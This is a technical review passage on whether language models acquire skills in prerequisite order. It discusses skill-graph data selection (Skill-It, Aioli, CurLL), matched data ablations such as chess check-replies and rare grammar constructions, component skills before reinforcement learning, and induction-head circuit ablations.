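| Easiest link first | 66.6% | 54.4% |
| Hardest link first | 82.8% | 62.4% |
| Equal shares | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Skill-It | 99.4% | 99.6% |

Skill-It beat random sampling by 36.5 percentage points, but sampling the five links equally accounts for 35.6 of those points. The unbalanced data contained the links in the ratio 1:1:1:3:5, so the fifth link made up 45% of the examples, yet the model did little better on it than guessing between the two possible answers. Equal sampling cut the fifth link to 20% of the examples, and accuracy rose to 98%.

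This is the best evidence in *Skill-it!* that some skills depend on others. If the fifth link were hard to learn only because it was rare, making it rarer should have made the model worse at it. The link's complexity can't explain the improvement either, because the task didn't change. The extra examples of the first three links must have helped.

Training from easiest to hardest did worse than the reverse order, even though the program kept mixing in some earlier material. This shows that a skill graph can't simply be read as a training schedule. One possible reason for the poor result is that the run was short and focused on the hardest links only near the end.

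With natural text, the differences were small. On 23 task categories from Natural Instructions, the average loss was 2.173 with random sampling, 2.115 with equal shares and 2.103 with Skill-It. Repeated runs varied by about 0.03, so Skill-It's advantage over equal shares could easily be chance.

The largest experiment used RedPajama, an open collection of training text from seven sources. Chen and colleagues took a model with 3 billion weights that had already trained on a trillion tokens, and trained it on 3 billion more tokens. They used the graph once to set a fixed mixture, with 42% from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They report that this model was more accurate after 1 billion extra tokens than one trained on equal shares was after 3 billion, but only slightly, with averages over eight tests of 64.4% and 64.3%. Estimating the graph had also taken a billion tokens of training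 for each of the seven sources. That total of 7 billion is more than the 3 billion tokens the graph was meant to help choose.

### Help without an order

These gains show that data for one skill can help a model learn another, but not that a model learns the two in that order during ordinary training. Chen and colleagues chose the data mixtures, and their starting models may already have known some of the skills. In their addition task, training on the tens digit helped models learn the ones digit, although an analysis of the sum would put the ones digit first.

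One could check the order directly by training a model on an ordinary mixture, recording when it acquires each skill, and counting how often it acquires the skill at the start of an arrow before the skill at the end. This would work only for pairs of skills that are joined by a single arrow and appear about equally often in the mixture.

The experiments are also weak evidence that the help depends on which skill is trained. LEGO has a partial control. Examples of the second link helped with the fourth while examples of the third did not, so extra practice on just any part of the task was not enough. The Spanish experiment has no such comparison. If summaries and sentiment questions in the same layout had also lowered the loss by 4%, the gain would have had little to do with Spanish or with generating questions.

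The arrows in the graph often seem to matter little. When Chen and colleagues removed all arrows between skills, Skill-It took 2,050 to 2,200 steps to reach a loss of 0.05 on the third LEGO link, compared with 2,000 with them. When the model had to learn all the digits in the addition task, Skill-It did about as well on average without the arrows. They made a clearer difference when the model had to learn all five LEGO links, because without them Skill-It gave too much weight to the hard links early on.

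### Finding skills by their loss curves

All of this requires examples that are already sorted by skill. Chen and colleagues also tried to recover the five LEGO links from unlabelled examples. They first grouped the examples by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. This put at most 38.4% of the examples with the right link, compared with about 20% by chance. Embeddings from models that hadn't trained on LEGO reached only about 25%.

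LEGO examples look much alike. "b = not y, r = val 1" could belong to a question about any link, and the skills differ in how many steps the model needs to find the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore tried grouping examples by when the model learned to answer them. They trained ten models on randomly chosen mixtures of the five skills and recorded the loss on each of 500 examples at 120 checkpoints. This gave each example 1,200 losses, and grouping by these reached 61%.

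Training on ten different mixtures helps separate skills that may improve together in a single run. If a mixture contains many examples of the second link and few of the fourth, the loss on second-link questions should fall earlier than the loss on fourth-link questions.

The method can't separate skills that a model always learns at the same time. This limits its use for studying prerequisites, because a composite skill that appears together with its component would end up in the same group. The method also puts each example in a single group, even if the example requires several skills. POLCA, the method of Kangaslahti and colleagues, avoids this by forming separate groups for each direction in which the weights move.

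### A re-test on six mixtures

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Skill-It with other methods for choosing training mixtures. The models had 160 million weights and were trained on text from SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. The baseline used equal shares of every source, which requires no extra training runs.

They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

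| Sources in the mixture | Perplexity with equal shares | Change with Skill-It |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.33 |
| GitHub, C4 | 36.0 | +0.55 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.73 |
| Research papers, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.57 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | −0.20 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | −0.18 |

Skill-It did better than equal shares on five of the six mixtures, a better record than any other existing method in the comparison. DoReMi, one of those methods, did worse than equal shares by as much as 6.9 points. But Skill-It lowered perplexity by at most 2%, and estimating the graph took one extra full training run per source. The last mixture required seven extra runs for an improvement of 0.7%.

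Shorter runs gave less reliable graphs. When Chen, Hu and colleagues limited graph estimation to half a run in total, Skill-It beat equal shares on only three of the six mixtures. On GitHub and C4, it now did about 1.3 points worse.

### Arrows that change during training

To find out why the methods sometimes failed, Chen, Hu and colleagues measured the real effects of each source at a given point in training. They stopped a run, continued it for 100 steps with each of several mixtures, and fitted the resulting losses with

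$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^t - \sum_j A_{ij}^t\,p_j^t.$$

In this equation, $A_{ij}^t$ is the effect of data from source $j$ on the loss for source $i$, so the indices are in the reverse of their order in *Skill-it!*. The superscript $t$ allows the effect to change during training. The equation explained about 95% of the variation in loss on average, so assuming a linear relationship over a short stretch of training was not the main problem.

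The problem was that the effects changed. In a run on equal parts of GitHub and C4, they estimated how much each source lowered the two losses combined.

| Step | Effect of GitHub data | Effect of C4 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.135 | 0.098 |
| 4,000 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

GitHub was the more useful source at step 2,000, but C4 was very slightly ahead by step 4,000. The arrow from GitHub to C4 also changed sign, because GitHub data slightly raised the loss on C4 at step 2,000 but slightly lowered it at step 4,000.

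Skill-It multiplies a fixed graph by the current losses, so the source it weights most can change when a different source has the highest loss. On GitHub and C4, the more useful source changed during training but the ranking of the losses did not, so Skill-It had no good way to adjust. For research papers and StackExchange, the more useful source never changed, and Skill-It did well.

This diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. The reversal at step 4,000 is tiny, and there are only two mixtures. Across methods and datasets, the accuracy of the estimated effects explained about half of the variation in how much a method improved over equal shares.

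If some skills were prerequisites of others, one would expect the arrows to change during training. Data for a component should help with a composite until the model has learned the component, and much less after that. But the sources here are far broader than skills, and any source tends to become less useful as the model learns what it contains. One can't tell from the measurements which of these two causes changed the arrows.

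The paper's method, also called Aioli, estimates the effects during the main run. It reserves part of each round for short stretches that draw mostly on one source at a time, records how every loss changes, and solves the resulting equations for $A^t$. It beat equal shares on all six mixtures, by 0.27 points on average. Skill-It's average improvement was 0.24 points, so the main advantages of re-estimating were that it took less compute and was more reliable.

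### Graphs based on school curricula

Estimating a graph with many skills takes too many training runs to be practical. *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 1,300 skills from educational frameworks for children up to about age ten. Estimating a graph of these skills would take about 900,000 paired runs.

People wrote the descriptions of these skills, and a language model, Gemma 3, used them to predict the arrows and rate the strength of each from 1 to 5. For example, counting up to 20 objects has an arrow of strength 5 to adding and subtracting numbers of up to three digits. An arrow like this is a judgement about what a pupil needs, and nobody measured whether training a model on counting helps it learn to add.

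Most arrows lead from younger to older age groups, which Kalyan and colleagues take as support for the graph. A few point backwards, such as one from an English skill to a science skill taught a year earlier, and they attribute these to errors by Gemma. But Gemma could have learned from its training text which topics schools teach first, so the general direction of the arrows is only weak evidence for the graph.

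Kalyan and colleagues also generated 23.4 billion tokens of text and questions for five age stages, without using the graph. They trained models with 135 million weights from scratch on this text. A language model graded the answers. Each reported score below is the sum of the scores on three kinds of question, with a maximum of 15.

| Training | Score on the youngest stage | Score on the oldest stage |
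|---|---|---|
| Youngest stage only | 12.62 | 6.73 |
| Oldest stage only | 10.43 | 9.82 |
| All stages, shuffled together | 12.73 | 9.79 |
| All stages, youngest to oldest | 11.56 | 10.44 |

Adding the four earlier stages in shuffled form did not improve results for the oldest stage, although it added more than 16 billion tokens. Training in order of age raised the score by about 0.6. The model could have built on earlier skills, or it could have benefited from seeing the oldest stage last, when no later training could overwrite it. The model trained on the oldest stage alone also had no later training and scored lower, so the earlier training did help. However, training first on the same amount of unrelated simple text might have helped just as much.

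The model trained in order also forgot some of what it had learned. Its largest losses relative to shuffled training were on physical development in the youngest stage and digital literacy in the next, the two areas with the fewest arrows to later skills. Kalyan and colleagues suggest that the model retains skills with many arrows because later ones depend on them. A simpler possible explanation is that later texts rarely mention some topics, so Gemma draws few arrows from them and the model gets little further practice on them.

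A graph can help select data without representing prerequisites. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MASS*, had a language model list the skills needed for 100,000 mathematics problems and linked two skills whenever they occurred in the same problem. The resulting graph had about 46,000 skills and 1.2 million undirected links. They then chose texts that resembled problems involving common skills and common combinations of skills. Models trained on the chosen texts did 3.3% to 5.9% better than models trained on the full datasets for the same number of tokens. The links record which skills are used together, so they give no reason to expect a model to learn one linked skill before another.

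### Later methods for choosing data

More recent methods keep the idea that data of one kind can help with another, but most no longer look for an order.

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *R&B*, estimate the effects from gradients that training computes anyway. For each pair of groups, they take the inner product of the two average gradients:

$$G_{ij} = \langle \nabla L_i, \nabla L_j\rangle.$$

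A large positive value means that training on either group helps the model learn the other. The method adds as little as 0.01% overhead to training and can be repeated in every round. But $G_{ij}$ always equals $G_{ji}$, so the method measures the same effect in both directions and can't show that A is a prerequisite of B but not the reverse.

Ge and colleagues also replaced human categories with groups of texts that have similar embeddings. This often lowered loss, even when they sampled all groups equally. The result is consistent with the failure of embeddings on LEGO, because groups can help balance a dataset without matching the separate skills a model learns.

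In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method they developed for choosing the pretraining data of Olmo 3. They train many small models on different mixtures and fit an equation that predicts the loss on each test task from each source's share of the mixture. The number of small models needed grows in proportion to the number of sources, and they use about three per source. For 64 sources, that is roughly 195 runs, compared with 2,080 to train one model on each source and each pair of sources. In an experiment with 64 sources, they combined this method with shares carried over from earlier versions of the dataset. A model with 1 billion weights trained on the resulting mixture needed about a third as many steps to match the final performance of training on the sources in their natural proportions. The fitted equation relates fixed shares to final losses, so it contains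 no information about which skills the models learned first.

*TiKMiX* (2025) provides evidence on whether different kinds of data strengthen one another. The researchers measured the influence of 254 mixtures on test performance and found that a weighted sum of the separate sources' influences predicted it well. A strict prerequisite should break this pattern, because examples of the composite skill would be nearly useless without data for the component skill and valuable with it.

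However, each sample contained only 100 million tokens. A model might need much more training to learn a component before it starts benefiting from examples of the composite, so additive effects over a short stretch don't rule out dependence over a whole run. Chen, Hu and colleagues also found an exception when they mixed books with C4. Increasing the share of books beyond a certain point made the model worse at predicting books. Some web text was evidently more useful for this task than additional books, although the experiment doesn't show which skills the model learned from the web text.

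## Withholding the data for an earlier skill

Chen and colleagues built their skill graphs from short runs that add or mix data. Researchers can test whether a model needs skill A to learn skill B during ordinary training by withholding A's data for a whole run and measuring when the model learns B. Michaud and colleagues did this with parity tasks, and none of their networks learned the composite task without data for its components. The experiment is harder with ordinary text because removing the examples of one skill nearly always changes something else too.

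### A matched ablation

In a data ablation, researchers train a model again with chosen data removed, masked or replaced. To test whether writing gerunds is a prerequisite for writing them in capitals, they would train one model on the full data and another on data with every passage that calls for a lower-case gerund replaced. Both datasets must contain the same number of capitalised gerunds, and the replacement text should call for an unrelated skill that is equally common and demanding, such as writing dates.

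The researchers also need a control skill that is about as rare and as hard as writing a gerund in capitals but doesn't involve gerunds. Writing a plural in capitals might work. If the model also learns the control skill late, the change to the data has slowed training in general. The researchers train a third model on data in which they replace an equal amount of randomly chosen text, to measure how much delay comes from losing any text at all. The acquisition times below are invented and are in billions of tokens.

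| Skill | Full data | Random text replaced | Lower-case gerunds replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerund | 80 | 82 | 125 |
| Gerund in capitals | 120 | 123 | 168 |
| Plural in capitals (control) | 110 | 113 | 116 |

Without lower-case gerunds in its training data, the model learns the composite skill 48 billion tokens later and the control skill 6 billion tokens later. The difference, 42 billion tokens, is the best estimate of the delay caused by the missing gerunds. When random text is replaced instead, the model learns both skills 3 billion tokens later, so the difference is zero.

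The size of the delay also helps separate the two forms of the prerequisite explanation. The model learned the gerund 45 billion tokens late. The composite should be late by about the same amount if it strictly requires the gerund, and by about 22 billion tokens if the model learns it at half speed without the gerund. The invented delay of 42 billion tokens fits the strong form much better. Real acquisition times vary between seeds, so each column would need several runs.

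### How the comparison can mislead

The first row of the table shows whether the ablation worked, which needs checking because a model can still learn gerunds from the capitalised examples. The gerund test can also miss the skill in a model that has it, since a model might form gerunds correctly in capitalised words but fail when asked for one in lower case, a request that never appeared in its training data.

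Removing text without replacing it shortens the training data. Repeating other text to fill the gap makes examples of other skills more common, possibly including the composite skill. Counting the composite's examples isn't quite enough to rule out a change in how well the data teaches it, because a thousand different capitalised gerunds probably teach more than a thousand copies of "WARNING".

A delay measured in tokens may also occur only because the model has become worse at predicting text in general. The control skill helps rule this out, as does comparing the two models at the same background loss, which is the loss on text that doesn't involve the skills under study. If the ablated model is still behind on the composite in that comparison, slower general progress can't explain the delay.

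Finally, deleting a passage removes it both as something to predict and as context for the text that follows. Masking keeps the passage as context but leaves the chosen tokens out of the loss, so the model gets no direct training in predicting them.

### Chess models that never train on replies to check

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) used masking to measure how much a skill depends on its own examples and how much on everything else. They trained transformers on chess games, Othello games, molecular strings, nested brackets and web text. For each skill, they kept a fraction $f$ of its targets in the loss and masked the rest.

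The main skill was responding to check in chess. In about 7% of positions, the player to move is in check and must make a move that leaves the king safe. Marosi and Antal scored a model by the probability it gave to legal replies, divided by the total probability it gave to legal replies and moves that leave the king in danger. They recorded the background loss at which this score passed a threshold, so they measured acquisition against the model's general progress instead of the number of training tokens.

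In models with 9.7 million weights, keeping only 10% of the replies to check delayed the skill by 0.40 nats, the unit of cross-entropy loss. The models had to become that much better at predicting the other moves before they reached the same score. The delay was nearly the same in models of up to 3 billion weights. Masking an equal density of random targets caused no delay.

It followed a simple rule. Take the odds of a legal reply, meaning the probability of legal moves divided by that of moves that leave the king in danger. At the same background loss,

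$$\text{odds}(f) = f\,\text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\,\text{odds}(0),$$

where $\text{odds}(1)$ comes from a model that kept all the targets and $\text{odds}(0)$ from one that kept none. For king safety, this predicted the results of partly masked models closely without any fitted constants.

A model trained without replies to check as targets still learns something from the rest of the games. Early in training, its odds were about 13% of those of the model trained with all of these targets. Later they were only about 1.5%, because the model with the targets improved much faster. The table applies these percentages to an invented position.

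| Stage | Legal share, all targets kept | 10% kept | None kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 83% | 52% | 39% |
| Later | 98% | 85% | 42% |

The rest of the data thus supplies part of the skill, and the gap left by the missing examples widens as training goes on.

Marosi and Antal also found that the model without these targets could choose well among the legal replies to a check but often failed to account for the check. One with 64 million weights put about half of its probability on moves that were illegal only because the king was in check. But when they compared only the legal replies, its top choice matched the player's move 64% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 68%.

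It had still read other players' replies to check as context, so they also trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs. On the first check of an unfamiliar game, these models ranked the legal replies almost as well as fully trained models did, but they were worse at telling which replies were legal. In pairs of positions where the legal move in one is illegal in the other, and vice versa, they preferred the legal move in both positions 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 93% to 97% for fully trained models.

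### What happens when the targets return

A model that has learned most of what a skill requires should need few examples to finish learning it. Marosi and Antal tested this by putting the masked targets back into the loss at different points in training and counting the tokens the model needed to reach a fixed score. They compared this count with the number a model of the same size needed from the start of training.

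From the latest chess checkpoints, the models needed at most 0.8% as many tokens. The figure was 3% to 7.5% when counting the 50 steps that prepared the optimizer, whose targets included no replies to check. In molecular strings, the withheld targets were digits that close a ring. The string "C1CCCCC1", for example, describes a ring of six carbon atoms, and the second 1 joins the last atom to the first. A model trained without these targets gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004, which rose to 0.36 two training steps after the targets were restored.

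The saving depended on how far the model had progressed. The next table gives the share of the usual tokens that a model needed at the background loss where a model with all the targets reaches the required score. The last column gives the share at a later point, according to the fitted trend, when further progress would have raised the fully trained model's odds by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on the logit scale).

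| Skill withheld | Share needed at the reference point | Share needed one logit later |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to check | 30% | about 2% |
| Singular and plural verbs in web text | 24% | about 3% |
| Ring-closing digits in molecular strings | 38% | about 10% |

Marosi and Antal tested whether a more advanced model simply learns anything faster by replacing the correct replies to check with other moves, according to a fixed, arbitrary code. Models trained from the start learned the coded replies about as quickly as the real ones, but models trained from the later checkpoints needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the coded replies as for the real ones. Much of the saving was therefore specific to the real skill.

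They found the same pattern for facts in a model with 7 billion weights. When training started from its last checkpoint, the model learned the capitals of countries using less than 2% of the usual number of tokens, but learning arbitrary pairings of capitals and countries took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true ones. When training started from three early checkpoints, the model didn't reach the required score within the runs.

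### Broad help or a named prerequisite

These results suggest that a skill depends on a great deal of other training. If learning to answer a check had depended mainly on one other skill, the training needed to learn it should have dropped sharply once the model acquired that skill. Instead, it fell steadily as the model improved overall.

Removing parts of the chess data supports this reading, with one qualification. Masking random groups of other positions reduced the help from the rest of the data by 19% or 33%, close to the share of positions masked, so the help was spread widely. However, masking positions where the king was not in check but a careless move would expose it reduced the help by 63%. These positions clearly mattered more than others, as one would expect of a partial prerequisite.

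Other possible prerequisites mattered less. When Marosi and Antal removed part of the internal representation that links attacked squares to king moves, the model needed only 2.9% more training to learn to answer a check. The edit removed only about half to two thirds of that link, so the rest may have been enough. They also trained a model on replies to checks by a knight, which a player can't block by putting a piece in between. Its probability of a legal move rose from 0.57 to 0.90 in other knight checks, but the probability fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35, in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. In this single run, practice on one kind of reply didn't help with another.

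The experiment doesn't rule out prerequisites, because it mostly withholds the later skill's own targets. In the gerund example, that would mean masking "RUNNING" but not "running". It therefore measures how much the rest of the data helps, but not which earlier skills are necessary. A chess model presumably has to know how the pieces move before it can find a legal reply, and none of the runs withheld the data that teaches this. The background loss falls as the model learns such things, so general progress could consist of acquiring many prerequisites, each with a small effect. The later skill would then become steadily easier to learn even if several of those prerequisites were strictly necessary.

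### A rare construction and its commoner relatives

An earlier experiment on English grammar withheld training data for specific constructions that might help a model learn a rarer one. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which put "a" in front of a plural noun. This construction occurs in only about one in 4,700 utterances of their training text, a 100-million-word collection meant to match the amount of language a person encounters while growing up.

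The researchers tested small transformers on phrases that weren't in the training text. For each phrase, the model had to prefer the correct version to four faulty ones, which swapped the adjective and the number or left out a word. Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full text scored about 70%. Models trained without any of the 2,448 examples they had found still scored 47%.

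Something else in the text must have taught the models the construction. As a check, Misra and Mahowald replaced the real examples with scrambled ones in the order "five beautiful a days". The models scored 37% on the scrambled construction, which they had seen many times, and about 43% on the real one, which they hadn't seen.

They then removed more common constructions that might have helped. Each time, they repeated other text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. They also trained a control model on data from which they had randomly removed as much text as in their largest ablation. To compare the models, they measured how much higher a probability each assigned to the correct phrases than the frequencies of the individual words would predict.

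Two related kinds of phrase made a clear difference: "a few days" and similar phrases, and sentences that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "6 months is a long time". Without such sentences, the unseen construction became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference, although they share the construction's sequence of adjective, number and noun. Removing random text did less harm than removing the helpful phrases.

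Balancing how often adjectives and numbers follow "a" also had a large effect. But it affected even a simple model that only counts four-word sequences, so the transformers may have relied partly on the same word-order statistics.

Apart from parity, this is one of the clearest cases in which removing a named source of help weakened a particular skill. The related phrases were not strictly necessary, however. When Misra and Mahowald left the rare construction in the training text, removing the related phrases had a much smaller effect. Examples of the construction itself could largely make up for the loss. The experiment also compared only finished models, so a lower score could reflect either a delay or a lasting deficit, and the results don't establish whether the models learned the more common phrases first.

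They also split the examples of the rare construction into two equal halves, one with more varied words than the other. Models generally learned the construction better from the varied half. This matters for any attempt to hold a skill's frequency fixed, because models may not learn a composite equally well from two datasets with the same number of composite examples.

### Other grammar ablations

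*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applied a similar method to a wide range of constructions from BLiMP, a standard set of grammar tests. Removing the constructions under test from the training data generally lowered accuracy only slightly, both for transformers and for LSTMs, an older type of network. The models must therefore have learned much of the grammar from other sentences.

Those other sentences may include direct examples that the filter missed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a prediction, to find the sentences that supported such generalisations. Some contained a related construction. Others contained the construction the filter was meant to remove, but with words that weren't on its lists. For example, the filter missed "those products", a plural determiner with a plural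 noun, because its list of nouns didn't include "products".

Leaks like this make a skill look less dependent on the removed data than it is. Misra and Mahowald tested for this by deliberately leaving 300 scrambled phrases in the data, more than their filter probably missed. Their results hardly changed, so leaks probably don't explain the 47%.

Learning a construction's form may also be a different skill from learning its meaning. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) found that models trained on a similar amount of text generalised to the form of sentences with "let alone" but not to their meaning. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) describes the same gap in several earlier studies of small models. More common constructions might therefore be enough to teach a model the form, while the meaning might depend on something these ablations didn't change.

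### Parallel phrases and learning from examples in a prompt

Some abilities, such as in-context learning, have no obvious training examples. If a prompt lists "fly, flew" and "sing, sang" and then gives "run", many models will answer "ran" without any change to their weights. Ordinary text contains few lists like this, so it isn't clear where models learn to use them.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, proposed that models learn to do in-context learning from pairs of phrases with a similar pattern. For example, a medical article might mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they trained a small model for one step on an earlier phrase and checked whether it became better at predicting the last token of a later one. They then replaced that token with a random one.

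The researchers continued training four sizes of GPT-2 on the altered text and tested them on nine tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the input. Accuracy above chance was 51% lower on average than after training on clean text. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it by less than 2%. After direct training on each task, the models trained on the altered text did about as well as those trained on text with random replacements, so they had mainly become worse at working out the task from the prompt.

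When Chen, Zhao and colleagues altered only the pairs that didn't simply repeat the same words, accuracy still fell by 38%, so repetition wasn't the whole explanation. Altering tokens that depended on distant text in other ways lowered accuracy by 17.5%.

The evidence that parallel phrases support in-context learning is therefore quite strong, but it is of limited use for explaining the order in which models learn, because the GPT-2 models had already finished their original training. The random tokens also do more than withhold practice, since they teach the model that an earlier pattern is a poor guide to what comes next. Removing an ability is also different from never teaching it. Marosi and Antal found that chess models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn them as models that had lost the skill needed to relearn it.

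Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead masked targets from the start of training. They wanted to know whether a model must learn to copy repeated sequences before it can learn other tasks from a prompt. Some researchers had suspected that it must, because the two abilities often appear at about the same time.

They trained models with 1 billion weights on about 42 billion tokens. For one model, they masked every target that it could have predicted by finding the same pair of tokens earlier in the text and copying, which removed 32% of the targets. At step 5,000, this model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13% of the time, compared with 94% for a normal model. A model with the same number of targets masked at random also reached 94%, so having fewer training targets didn't cause the drop.

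Even so, the model that was bad at copying began to learn other tasks from prompts at about the same time as the normal model. In these tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the model had to produce the answer itself. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the model that was bad at copying finished with an average of 22%, compared with 15% for the normal model.

Şahin and colleagues came close to the matched design by suppressing a named skill from the start, including a random control and timing the later skill. Their result is evidence that strong copying is not a strict prerequisite. It doesn't show that models can do without copying altogether, since the masked model could still copy to some extent. It is also compatible with the results on parallel phrases, because masking repetitions leaves most other parallels in place.

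### Component skills before reinforcement learning

The clearest claims that models need component skills come from research on training after pretraining. Developers often first train a model on correct worked answers (supervised fine-tuning), then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Cheng, Yin and colleagues studied questions that combine recall with reading. The model learned invented biographies during fine-tuning, and the prompt contained further facts. For example, to give the occupation of a new editor's business partner, the model might have to find the editor's name in the prompt, then recall who the partner is and what that person does.

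Researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen-2.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on recall questions, reading questions or both. They then gave every copy the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 questions that required both skills. Only the model with both skills generalised well to new combinations. Models that lacked either skill improved much less.

Leaving out the reading questions did so much harm that the smaller amount of training data can't easily explain it. There were only 2,651 reading questions, compared with 88,031 recall questions. But the researchers didn't replace the reading questions with an unrelated task of the same size, so they can't rule out that practice with longer prompts helps more generally.

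Fine-tuning on the combined questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar chains of relations but only 18% on chains with a relation absent from the training questions. Fine-tuning on the components alone gave 35% on the familiar chains and 24% on the chains with a new relation. Training on the components was a better starting point for reinforcement learning, but the model couldn't combine them reliably without further training.

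Huang, He and colleagues (2024) had found something similar in *Laying the Foundation First?*. Extra arithmetic practice raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy on difficult word problems only from 13.6% to 13.8%. Training the model to apply arithmetic in word problems raised accuracy to 24.7%, and doing both in sequence raised it to 28.1%, so the arithmetic practice helped mainly when the model also learned where to use it.

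### Learning a component inside the composite

Training a component skill separately isn't always the best way to teach it. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to apply chains of functions to strings of letters. They fine-tuned the models on chains of three functions, then left 8 of the 24 functions out of the reinforcement learning data. The models became worse at new chains that included the missing functions.

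Putting the functions back into the training data as isolated exercises did little to improve performance on longer chains, but putting them back in short chains largely restored it. The models seem to have needed practice in passing a result from one function to the next as well as in the functions themselves. Models trained only on chains of three functions also did well on single functions, so they had learned the individual functions from the chains.

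In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested more directly whether composite examples can replace a missing component. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. The composite task was to apply a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. The table gives accuracy on new sequences after reinforcement learning.

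| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 17% | 23% | 40% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 99% | 99% | 87% |

The third row counts against G being a strict prerequisite, even though the first row seems to suggest that it is one. After 300 mixed sequences, models that had never practised G separately could solve some composites but still scored almost zero on G alone. An acquisition-time study would record this as an inversion, although the models were evidently carrying out G within the sequences.

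The last row shows that separate practice still helped a great deal. Chen and colleagues' definition would also require counting the extra G examples before drawing an arrow from G to the composite.

The second row has another possible explanation besides missing skills. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. The two Qwen models could do F and G almost perfectly but solved none of the test sequences before reinforcement learning. Gemma also solved none of them, but it occasionally solved a training sequence, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to begin working.

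### Why this doesn't settle the order in pretraining

All these models had already been trained on a large amount of text, so a model may have learned a component even if it was left out of fine-tuning. Qwen-2.5 could certainly read a paragraph before Cheng, Yin and colleagues trained it on reading questions. The experiments therefore measure what a little extra training adds to a model that already has many skills.

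The reinforcement learning in Qu's experiment also gave a model no reward for a sequence unless every step was correct, whereas in pretraining, partial skill usually helps a model predict text. Component skills could therefore be necessary for learning a composite skill through reinforcement learning but only speed up learning the same skill from text.

The researchers also chose the order, training the components first and the composite afterwards. Pretraining on web text includes both from the beginning, and a model may learn them in either order or together. To find out which happens, researchers would have to use the matched design from the first step of pretraining and save checkpoints often enough to see the delay.

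## Tracing dependence inside the network

Suppose that removing lower-case gerunds from the training data delays learning of the gerund in capitals by 42 billion tokens. The finished model may form "running" on its way to "RUNNING", or it may go straight from "run" to "RUNNING", having learned from the lower-case examples only which verbs double their last letter. Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment left a similar doubt. Networks with one hidden layer benefited from the component tasks, but perhaps only because they learned from those tasks which bits mattered.

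To find out whether a model uses the components behind one skill to perform another, researchers have to intervene on the network. They can ablate a component, which means replacing its output with zero, with its average or with its output on a different text. Ablating a component of a finished model tests whether the model needs it to perform a skill. To test whether the model needs the component to learn that skill, researchers can suppress it throughout training.

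The two tests can give different answers because a model may no longer use a mechanism it needed while learning. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a feature may lose its function during training but become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still damages the model.

### How an induction head copies

The induction head, a type of attention head, is one of the best-understood cases of dependence inside a transformer. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. At each position, a head computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then brings over values mainly from the positions whose keys match best.

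An induction head uses this to continue a repeated sequence. Take a text that mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches another "Mr".

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Dursley" attends to the position just before it and copies over what it finds. The model's internal state at "Dursley" now records that the preceding token was "Mr".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, the second "Mr".
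3. This query matches the key at "Dursley", because the induction head builds its keys from the record of the preceding token.
4. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the output, which makes it more probable as the next token.

Without the previous-token head, nothing at "Dursley" would show that it came after "Mr". The query could then match only the earlier "Mr", and copying from there would give "Mr" again.

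*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested this dependence in trained language models. Removing eight previous-token heads from a 1-billion-weight Pythia model lowered its accuracy on artificial repeated sequences from 4.05% to zero, while removing matched random heads left it at 4.40%. In an OLMo model of the same size, accuracy fell from 1% to zero, compared with 2.2% after removing random heads. Both drops are in the expected direction, but accuracy started so low that the test is weak.

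The effects were larger in GPT-2 small. In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) first pruned the model to the connections it needed to keep its original answer on each text. They then removed the paths they had linked to the previous-token skill. On texts that required induction, the model gave its original answer 8% of the time after this removal, compared with 58% or 29% after random removals of different sizes.

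However, removing the induction paths also reduced accuracy to zero on texts chosen to test the previous-token skill. The researchers argue that the induction paths contain the previous-token paths, which would explain this result. But each removal destroyed both skills, so the experiment can't show which skill depends on the other. Testing that would require removing only the parts that induction adds.

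### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

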